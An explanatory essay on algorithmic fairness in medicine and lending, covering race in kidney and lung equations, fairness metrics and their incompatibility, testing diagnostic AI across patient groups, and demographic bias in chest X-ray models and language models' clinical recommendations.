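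After a task force of kidney specialists recommended a race-neutral equation, the national transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022. In January 2023, it took a second step and began crediting affected Black candidates for lost waiting time, according to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate among other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly in parallel.

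Correcting the formula did not fix every case. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre, 109 gained waiting time, 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed as proof, and nine had died.

A lower estimate of kidney function can also disadvantage a patient, because doctors reduce the dose of some cancer drugs when the kidneys are weak, and drug trials exclude people whose estimates are too low. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten drugs in which including or removing the race term changed the recommendation for up to 18% of patients. Reducing the dose prevents poisoning if the new estimate is right, but leaves the patient with too little treatment if the estimate is too low.

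### Race in lung equations

In a lung function test, a patient blows into a spirometer, and the laboratory compares the result with that of healthy people of the same age, height and sex. Many laboratories also matched patients by race. Suppose a Black patient blows out 2.9 litres and the laboratory treats anything under 80% of the expected value as abnormal. If it expects 3.4 litres from a Black patient, the result is 85% and looks normal. If it expects 3.8 litres regardless of race, the result is 76% and may lead to a diagnosis.

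The race-specific comparison is a problem because healthy people's lung function also reflects how they grew up. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* mentions childhood pollution and poor nutrition as more plausible explanations for racial differences in lung function than innate differences. If pollution has reduced lung function among many Black people, an equation that compares a Black patient only with other Black people treats part of the damage as normal.

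In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the US professional body for lung specialists, recommended race-neutral equations for interpreting lung function tests. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises research finding that low lung function had similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race, and that adjusting for race did not improve the prediction of illness. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* estimates that the change raises the number of Black patients classified as having restriction (lungs that hold too little air) by nearly 40%.

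A worse lung function result can bring earlier treatment or disability benefits, but it can also disqualify someone from becoming a firefighter or raise an insurance premium. Surgeons may hesitate to remove a lung cancer if they think the patient has too little lung capacity to spare. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that white and Hispanic patients more often had normal results after the change in equations, so some of them could lose benefits.

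The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, suspended its switch to the new equations over their possible effects on benefits and cancer surgery. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) reports a survey of 66 lung clinicians, only about half of whom said their laboratories had adopted the equations. The true share may be lower, since just 29% of those invited replied and most worked at academic centres. Vyas and Levy explain that lungs have proved harder than kidneys because there is no definitive measure of lung function to show which equation is right.

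They still urge hospitals to switch. They cite evidence that Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal later lost lung function faster, which suggests that the old equations missed real disease. They both belong to a group that supports the change, and Vyas co-wrote the study behind that evidence. But their answer on surgery is persuasive. If surgeons reject patients because a number has changed when the patients' lungs have not, they should revise how they use the number.

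### The dispute over race-aware risk estimates

Vyas and Levy count at least eight clinical algorithms whose developers have removed race since 2020. One estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, the original calculator, introduced in 2007, estimated lower chances for Black and Hispanic women, which steered them towards further surgery, with more complications and slower recovery. These women's lower success rates probably reflected income, education and insurance. The developers removed race in 2021.

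Leaving race out can also harm Black patients. Chakradeo and colleagues cite a diabetes score from the Framingham study, a long-running American health study with mostly white participants. The score overestimated risk for white patients and underestimated it for Black patients. If doctors use such a score to choose whom to test, they will miss more diabetes among Black patients, and a race-aware version could send more of these patients for testing. More representative data might solve the problem without using race, but the lender in the Coots audit had records from every group, and a blind model trained on them still misjudged Black borrowers and women.

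Race plays different roles in different medical formulas, though people on both sides often argue as if its role were always the same. In the lung equations, it changes what counts as normal, so it can hide damage the test is meant to find. In a diabetes score, it helps predict something doctors can later check. Even a correct prediction can do harm, however, if doctors respond by offering the patient less. A lower predicted chance of a successful vaginal birth can lead to a cesarean, for example, whereas a higher predicted risk of diabetes leads to a cheap blood test. Race also stands in for causes such as income, and developers who can measure those causes directly have less reason to use race.

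### Models that recognise race in an image

Leaving race out of a model that reads X-rays may not be possible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models' area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could identify race from such images.

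Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. In most cases the models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they beat chance even on images shrunk to four pixels by four. They also predicted race from images filtered so heavily that a person could not make out any anatomy.

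Later studies have found some of the signal for race outside the organs that doctors are examining. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research that identified race from the distribution of brightness alone, and other work that traced much of the signal to technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models relied mostly on areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* could not predict race nearly as well from heart ultrasound, and concluded that its models were relying on other differences between the patient groups. Models can also learn race without images, as Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) showed using only vital signs in *Bias in vital signs?*.

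Developers have not found a reliable way to erase this information. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the models' internal data that tracked race linearly, but a more flexible program could still recover race with a score of 0.91. Leaving demographics out of the training text does not guarantee equal results either. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found significant racial differences in false alarms in 25 of 26 models whose training reports never mentioned patients' demographics. Whether the ability to detect race causes such differences is a separate question.

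Blindness to race can therefore mean either not being given a patient's race or being unable to infer it, and in people the two usually go together. A radiologist who cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray cannot treat the image differently because of it. A model with no field for race may still have that information. A hospital that buys such a model can truthfully say that nobody gave it race, but this tells patients very little about how it will treat them.

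### Whether one rule can serve both fields

A ban on using race makes more sense in lending than in medicine. A lender that adds race gains very little accuracy and mostly protects its own money, at the expense of people who are often already disadvantaged. A hospital may be able to use a patient's race to find that patient's disease earlier. But when a score determines who gets a kidney or an operation, the decision resembles lending because an unfavorable prediction can exclude the patient. The hospital then needs a stronger justification for including race.

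Excluding sex from lending models is harder to justify on these grounds, because the audit suggests that the ban costs women money. A model that ignores sex already charges careful women for men's defaults, which weakens a careful man's objection that a model using sex would charge him for other men's defaults. Both models judge each applicant by how a group has repaid, and leaving sex out only makes that group larger.

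A deployer needs to know people's race and sex to check a model's results, even if the model may not use that information to score them. Hospitals often have it. US lenders generally may not collect it from applicants for non-mortgage loans, so the platform in the Coots audit had to rely on estimates.

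## Choosing a measure of unequal treatment

An institution that knows people's race and sex can compare its model's results for different groups, but it first has to decide which results to compare. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) sorts the usual measures in credit scoring into three families, which compare approval rates, errors, and the reliability of predictions. Each family captures a different kind of unequal treatment, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

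### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest complaint is that a lender approves people from one group less often. Equal approval rates, which computer scientists call statistical parity, would mean that for groups A and B

$$\Pr(\text{approved} \mid A) = \Pr(\text{approved} \mid B)$$

Auditors usually express the gap as the adverse impact ratio, here Pr(approved | B) / Pr(approved | A). Coots and colleagues call this ratio the most common way to assess the fairness of lending algorithms.

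Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. The rule comes from federal guidance on how employers select staff, and computer scientists have borrowed it. For example, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) uses 0.8 as the threshold in a formal test. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) object that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that as a rough test it flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

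A small lender that approves 14 of 20 applicants from group A and 11 of 20 from group B has an approval-rate ratio of 0.79 and fails the four-fifths test, although chance could easily produce that difference. A large lender that approves 60,000 of 100,000 applicants from group A and 49,000 of 100,000 from group B has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of the other passes with a ratio of 0.92, but it refuses the second group five times as often.

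A more basic objection is that even a model that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would produce unequal approval rates whenever base rates differed between groups. The philosopher Brian Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that many researchers reject equal approval rates as a requirement of fairness for this reason. The ratio can still be useful, because someone who shares Eidelson's concern about patterned inequality has reason to care who gets loans, however accurate the model is. But a low ratio alone cannot show whether the model has misjudged anyone.

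### A loan model with equal and unequal results

Applicants who would have repaid can make a different complaint, that the lender wrongly refuses people like them more often than others. Equal error rates would require

$$\Pr(\text{refused} \mid \text{would repay}, A) = \Pr(\text{refused} \mid \text{would repay}, B)$$

and an equal chance of approval for people in each group who would default. Computer scientists call the two requirements together equalized odds. The requirement about people who would repay is often called equal opportunity.

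Someone might also complain that a score of 10% overstates her risk but not that of a man with the same score. Calibration within groups rules this out. For every score s, it requires

$$\Pr(\text{default} \mid \text{score}=s, A) = \Pr(\text{default} \mid \text{score}=s, B) = s$$

Predictive parity is the counterpart of calibration for yes-or-no decisions. In lending, it means that approved applicants from each group repay at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still fail this test. The cause is the same inframarginality that makes default rates misleading.

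Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and we know what every applicant would do with a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved, and repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, but default | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 120 | 340 |

The lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of 1,000 from group B. In both groups 90% of approved applicants repay, so the model satisfies predictive parity. The wrongful refusal rate is also equal, since the lender refuses 10% of the applicants who would repay in each group (80 of 800 in A and 60 of 600 in B). But the lender approves 40% of the applicants who would default in group A and only 15% in group B, and its adverse impact ratio is 0.75.

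Applicants in group B who would repay are therefore at least as likely to be approved as those in group A. A perfect model would also have an adverse impact ratio of 0.75, because it would approve exactly the 800 applicants in group A and the 600 in group B who would repay. The remaining difference in approval rates is among applicants who would default, and it is unclear which group this harms. The lender approves a larger share of them in group A, but a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal.

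Atif and Giudici stress that most fairness measures assess a model together with a decision rule, so a model can look more or less fair when the lender changes the cut-off. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B have a predicted risk below 10%, while 95% of A and 90% of B have a predicted risk below 20%. Raising the cut-off from 10% to 20% increases the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.95, with no change to the model.

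### A diagnostic test with equal error rates

In the second example, a hospital tests 1,000 patients from each of two groups for a disease. The base rate, or prevalence, is 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Have the disease, and flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Have the disease, but missed | 20 | 5 |
| Healthy | 800 | 950 |
| Healthy, but flagged | 80 | 95 |

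In both groups, the test misses 10% of sick patients and gives false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. But it flags 260 people in group A, of whom 180 are ill, and 140 in group B, of whom 45 are ill. A flag is therefore correct 69% of the time in group A and 32% of the time in group B.

The difference comes entirely from how common the disease is in each group. Group B has more healthy people who can test positive by mistake and fewer sick people for the test to find. The hospital calls back about two healthy people for every case the test detects in group B, but fewer than one for every two cases detected in group A.

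### Why the measures conflict

This conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, software used in criminal courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in one Florida county, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The software's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. The two sides' figures could both be correct because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

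Chouldechova shows that simple arithmetic links the measures. In a group of n patients, b is the base rate, m is the missed-case rate, f is the false alarm rate, and v is the share of flags that are right.

1. The group has nb sick patients, and the test finds nb(1 − m) of them.
2. A share v of all flags is right, so for each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v false alarms. The total number of false alarms is nb(1 − m)(1 − v)/v.
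3. Dividing by the n(1 − b) healthy patients gives the false alarm rate:

$$f = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If v and m are the same in both groups but b is not, f has to differ. The equation also works for the loan example, with repayment in place of disease and approval in place of a flag. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of approved applicants repay (v) and 10% of applicants who would repay are denied (m). If 80% of applicants in one group would repay and 60% in the other (b), the lender approves 40% of the applicants who would default in the first group and 15% in the second (f).

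Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three requirements:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

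$$b\,x + (1-b)\,y = b, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-b)\,y = b\,(1-x)$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. Everyone with the disease would then score 100% and everyone else 0%.

The three requirements are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Chouldechova's equation allows another exception for yes-or-no tests. If a test never raises a false alarm, all its flags are right, and it can miss the same share of cases in both groups even when the base rates differ.

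The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a compromise called Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. It is a weaker condition than calibration and is compatible with equal error rates outside these special cases. Anyone who adopts Spanning still has to explain why it is enough for fairness.

The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment. When two groups have different base rates, replacing the model with a loan officer would not remove the conflict, though it may go unnoticed because the officer never writes down a probability.

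### Whether scores should mean the same for every group

Hedden thinks the conflict is less serious than it looks because only calibration is plausibly a requirement of fairness. He imagines giving everyone a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then assigning people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above one half.

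In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have coins with a 60% chance and ten have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land as expected, each room has ten heads and ten tails. In room A, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten people whose coins land tails, and tails for one of the ten whose coins land heads. In room B, it is wrong for four of the ten in each group. The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal, because the chances in room B are closer to 50%.

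Nobody has treated the people in room B unfairly, so Hedden concludes that equal error rates cannot be necessary for fairness. The algorithm violates every one of the eleven statistical criteria he examines except calibration. He allows that such violations may still be evidence of unfairness in real cases.

In a variation, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. To be calibrated, an algorithm then has to use each person's room as an input. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden would drop the blindness requirement. US lenders have to do the opposite, as the Coots audit showed.

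Race and sex have a history of oppression and shape people's lives, unlike the rooms in Hedden's example. Hedden accepts this but replies that one case of fair prediction that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Even if Hedden is right about coins, a high error rate for Black applicants may have causes that a lender should investigate, such as missing credit records.

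Hedden argues that without calibration, a score's value as evidence would depend on a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. She imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. Of the people who score 8, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of white women aged 20. The scores are calibrated by race and age, but this does not settle what Emily's score means.

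A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and statistics alone do not determine which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration for every possible group would solve it, but only a perfect model could achieve that. Someone who knew the right group for each person could look up the correct probability directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

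Hedden says he is concerned with unfairness to people because of their group membership, which falls between unfairness to individuals and unfairness to groups. Hu replies that a model combines many features and does not assess a white woman as a woman or as a white person, so a statistic about women cannot show that it treated her badly because she is a woman. Showing that requires further facts, such as that the developer had too few women's records to train the model on.

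Hu accepts that calibration may have other justifications, such as helping investigators find problems. Her argument is strongest against a lender that tells an applicant that the score must be fair because the model is calibrated by race. It is a weaker defense for a lender that knows its model overestimates women's risk, because a woman who pays too much can point to better evidence about women with records like hers without claiming that her sex determines her true risk.

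Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not think a lack of calibration in settings such as hiring is automatically unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be judged differently.

Benjamin Eva's proposal, base rate tracking, replaces calibration with a looser requirement that differences between groups' average scores match differences in their base rates. Hu objects that groups' averages can hide errors that cancel out. For example, if a model overestimates risk for older drivers with good credit and underestimates it for those with bad credit, the average for older drivers can be accurate even though those with good credit are still rated too risky.

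### Belief, action and errors

Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a different reason to give calibration less weight. She argues that a score's reliability bears on what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how we act. She describes a mother who finds a live bat in the house where her baby has been. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake differ.

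Hellman therefore looks at how a model balances its two types of error. If it makes many false accusations and few missed detections for one group, and the reverse for another, someone may be taking errors against the first group less seriously. She treats such a difference as a reason for suspicion, not proof of unfairness, because it may also reflect different base rates. The underlying data may contain bias, or the institution may be compounding an earlier injustice.

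This evidence needs care because Hellman describes the comparison sometimes in terms of errors and sometimes in terms of error rates, and two groups can be equal on one measure but unequal on the other. In the worked examples, the loan model makes one wrongful refusal for every wrongful approval in both groups. Its wrongful refusal rate is also 10% in both, but its wrongful approval rate is 40% in group A and 15% in group B. The diagnostic test has the same error rates in both groups, but it makes four false alarms per missed case in group A and 19 in group B.

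Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, agrees that the consequences of errors matter, but argues that equal false positive rates do not measure whether an institution weighs those consequences fairly. His example is a lecturer who marks two classes. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both classes, each B the lecturer gives has an 80% chance of being correct. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in the first class, two of them mistaken, and 20 in the second, four of them mistaken. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in the first class get a B, compared with 40% in the second.

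A student in the second class might complain that they faced a greater risk of error. Long replies that the 40% rate does not show this, because the lecturer applied the same standard to both classes. The rate is higher because fewer students in the second class deserved an A. To equalise the rates, the lecturer would have to mark equally promising papers differently.

In Long's view, miscalibration is different because it amounts to using unequal thresholds. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a score of 10% or more, but women who score 10% actually have an 8% risk. The lender then refuses women at an actual risk of 8% and men at 10%, which gives less weight to the harm of wrongly refusing a woman. The profit test in the Coots audit checked for the same kind of error in loan prices.

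*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) adds that a group's false positive rate can change even when the institution treats the people it already assesses the same as before. In the loan example, 60 of group B's 600 good borrowers are wrongly refused. If 400 obviously safe applicants from group B also apply and the lender approves them all, the wrongful refusal rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the same 60 people are still refused. The paper also shows that worse predictions can lower a group's false positive rate.

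These arguments defeat a simple rule that error rates must be equal, but calibration is not enough either, as Long accepts. Suppose 15% of borrowers in a poor neighbourhood default. A lender that ignores their individual records and gives everyone there a score of 15% is perfectly calibrated for that neighbourhood. If it refuses anyone who scores above 10%, it refuses everyone there, including those who would have repaid. Those borrowers can fairly complain that the lender could have learned more about them, and their high wrongful refusal rate would reveal the problem.

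### Disadvantaged groups and the limits of statistics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and someone could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. They think the reasons to care about such a gap can depend on its history. If past injustice helped cause the gap, an institution that endorses the model reinforces that injustice.

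This explains why Hedden's rooms seem harmless while a similar gap between Black and white borrowers may not. The account also avoids levelling down, because making the model worse for the advantaged group would not remove the unfairness. But no formula can determine which groups are disadvantaged or how much accuracy it is reasonable for others to lose, so the account requires judgment on both. Overall accuracy can also hide the type of error that matters. A test that makes equally many mistakes in two groups may miss disease in one and raise false alarms in the other.

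Ben Green and Lily Hu question the whole practice of inferring fairness from statistics. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, they argue that treating incompatible statistics as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory". Kleinberg and colleagues proved that certain statistics cannot all be equal. This creates a moral dilemma only if fairness requires them all to be equal, which most of the philosophers discussed here deny.

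Measures of unequal treatment also don't show what an institution does with a score. The encyclopedia notes that a higher rate of false positives for Black defendants seems unfair if a false positive leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. Medical scores can also help or exclude people, as with the lung equations.

### Refusals and missed disease

The costs of errors can be turned into a threshold. In Long's simplest model, the decision-maker should act when the probability of the outcome exceeds

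$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where each C is the cost of that error compared with the correct decision. For a lender, a false alarm is a wrongful refusal and a miss is a loan to someone who defaults.

Suppose a lender earns $400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,600 on one that ends in default. Its threshold for default risk is 400/(400 + 3,600), or 10%. This calculation counts only the lender's money. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $600, and a default costs the borrower $1,400 in damaged credit and other harm, the threshold rises to 1,000/(1,000 + 5,000), or about 17%, and an applicant with a 12% risk of default would then get the loan.

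Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticises most definitions of algorithmic fairness for treating bias as a departure from what maximises the decision-maker's profit, which leaves out the interests of disadvantaged groups. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups. A lender may give its own profit considerable weight, but it cannot show that it has treated applicants' interests fairly by counting only its own losses.

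In diagnosis, the patient bears most of the harm from either error. If missing a tumour is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary CT scan, the hospital should order a scan whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. In the diagnostic example, a flagged patient has a 69% chance of disease in group A and a 32% chance in group B. Both are above 2%, so a doctor should order the scan in either group, but should be less confident about a flag in group B. The difference matters more if a flag leads straight to surgery. If an unnecessary operation is as bad as failing to operate on a sick patient, the threshold is 50%, so only group A's flags justify operating without a further test.

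A hospital screening for a dangerous but treatable disease has good reason to compare missed-case rates between groups first. A patient who is wrongly told she is healthy may not find out until it is too late to treat the disease, whereas a follow-up test can usually correct a false alarm. A wrongly refused borrower may be able to try another lender, but she can still lose a home or a business because of the refusal.

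In lending, the wrongful refusal rate most closely reflects the complaint of borrowers who would have repaid but were refused. Atif and Giudici report research that also favours comparing error rates in credit scoring, because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals have different costs. But a lender can only estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid. It can check more directly whether approved borrowers from different groups with the same score default equally often, which also matters for the interest rates it charges.

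Even missed-case rates need careful comparison. If women come for screening earlier than men, their tumours may be smaller and harder to see, and the software may miss more of them even if it performs equally well for both sexes on tumours of the same size. A hospital should compare patients at a similar stage of disease before attributing a gap in missed cases to the software. Even if the gap disappears, women whose small tumours were missed can still complain if a better reading would have found the tumours.

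## Testing a diagnostic system across groups of patients

Suppose a hospital plans to buy chest X-ray software that, according to the seller, misses 5% of cases. If 90% of the ill patients in the seller's test were white, the software could have missed 3% of cases among white patients and 23% among everyone else. The hospital can find out only by counting the errors in each group separately.

### How to run the test

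1. Choose the groups before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the comparisons that look best. Sex, age and race are the usual choices. Combinations such as older women matter too, because an average for all women can hide them.
2. Establish which patients really had the disease, from evidence such as biopsies, CT scans or later diagnoses. If the only evidence is one radiologist's report, the test measures agreement with that radiologist.
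3. Count missed cases and false alarms in each group at the threshold the hospital will use. Two groups can have the same area under the curve and still have different missed-case rates at a particular threshold.
4. Repeat the test at the hospital, with its own patients, scanners and software.

Local testing matters partly because other software may process an image before the diagnostic model does. Some hospitals, for example, use AI to clean up noisy scans. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for 12 chest conditions on X-rays cleaned up by each of three such programs. The gap between men's and women's error rates widened significantly in eight of the 36 combinations of condition and program, and narrowed significantly in none. Most of the changes were modest, but a hospital that tested only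 the diagnostic model would have missed them.

Small groups make results hard to interpret. If the software misses 4 of 40 ill patients, its missed-case rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result) runs from about 4% to 23%. With 40 misses among 400 ill patients, the interval narrows to about 7% to 13%. But if 2% of patients in the group have the disease, the hospital has to test about 20,000 of them to find 400 who are ill.

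"No significant difference" can mean that the software worked about equally well for two groups or that the researchers had too few patients to tell. Wohlrapp and colleagues found no significant changes by race, but their margins of error were wide, and some significant changes appeared when they left out the smallest groups. Comparing many groups creates the opposite risk, of finding differences that aren't real. If the software works equally well for everyone, twenty comparisons at the usual 5% significance level will still produce one false difference on average.

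### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In the best-known study of this kind, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public American collections with 707,626 images in total. They measured how often the models labelled an ill patient's X-ray "no finding". In the largest collection, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate of missed disease was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

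The same groups had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues infer that the models wrongly tended to classify these patients as healthy, since models that were only less accurate for them would have made more errors of both kinds. But differences in base rates could produce a similar pattern. If disease is rarer or milder in young people, their scores will tend to be lower, and a single threshold will miss more of those who are ill. Among patients the models classified as healthy, young patients were less likely to be ill than older ones. Missed diagnoses still matter to the young patients who are ill, but this finding makes the gap weaker evidence of a faulty model.

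The labels may also be less accurate for some groups than for others, since software had extracted them from radiologists' reports and nobody had checked its accuracy for each group. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 ill men and 10 of 100 ill women, and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people. If the labelling software wrongly marks 20 healthy women as ill, the model will correctly classify 18 of them as healthy, but the test will count those 18 as misses. The missed-case rate for women will then appear to be 28 of 120, or 23%, although the model works equally well for both sexes.

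Biased labels can also hide a diagnostic gap between groups that the model has learned from radiologists. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accept that their labels are a biased record of who was ill. They think the models probably amplified underdiagnosis by doctors, but confirming this would require independent evidence of disease.

In one of the three collections, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the models missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. The test set had only 37 usable samples from that age group, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its doctors are studying. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the gaps between its own patient groups will match those in a published study.

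Large gaps by age persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed cases between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Wohlrapp and colleagues also tested diagnostic models on the original chest X-rays and brain scans. The largest difference in error rates averaged 17 percentage points between age groups, 5 between the sexes and 7 between racial groups, though only the X-rays had data on race.

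Models can recognise race and sex in an X-ray, and researchers have asked whether this ability is associated with underdiagnosis. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026), a study mainly about privacy, examined this question in a sample of 15,000 patients from CheXpert, one of the collections in the 2021 study, and 15,000 from the NIH collection. Foundation models turned each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained small classifiers to detect disease from those numbers. They used 10,500 patients from each collection for training, 1,500 for setting thresholds and 3,000 for testing. They also measured how well a simple program could identify a patient's age, race and sex from the same numbers.

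How strongly a model encodes a trait does not reliably predict whether it misses more disease in one group. On the CheXpert dataset, the three foundation models encoded sex most strongly, with an area under the curve of 0.89 to 1.00, yet the difference in missed-case rates between men and women was close to zero. They encoded race less strongly, at 0.68 to 0.78, but their missed-case rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

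Askari and Golnari then erased the demographic information that a simple linear program could read, and retested two of the foundation models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the missed-case rate was for each group than for its comparison group. The age groups are compared with patients aged 60 to 80, and Black patients with white patients.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, erased |
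|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The age gaps shrank, which suggests that the classifiers had relied on age-related information in a way that hid disease in younger patients. The evidence on race is weaker because the confidence interval for the change with BiomedCLIP included zero. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and a more flexible program could still recover some of the erased information. The gaps were smaller in the NIH images, where the missed-case rate was one to four points higher for women than for men.

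### Changing only the patient's described identity

Language models read written descriptions, so researchers can also test them by submitting the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's demographic details. For example, the patient might be a white man in one version and a Black woman in another.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran such a test on nine models in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024) and published a larger version in 2025. For each emergency case, they asked the models how urgent it was, whether the patient needed more tests, what treatment to give, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The 2025 version used 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). TechTarget reports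 that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and that one of the 32 versions gave no patient background.

The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

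In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

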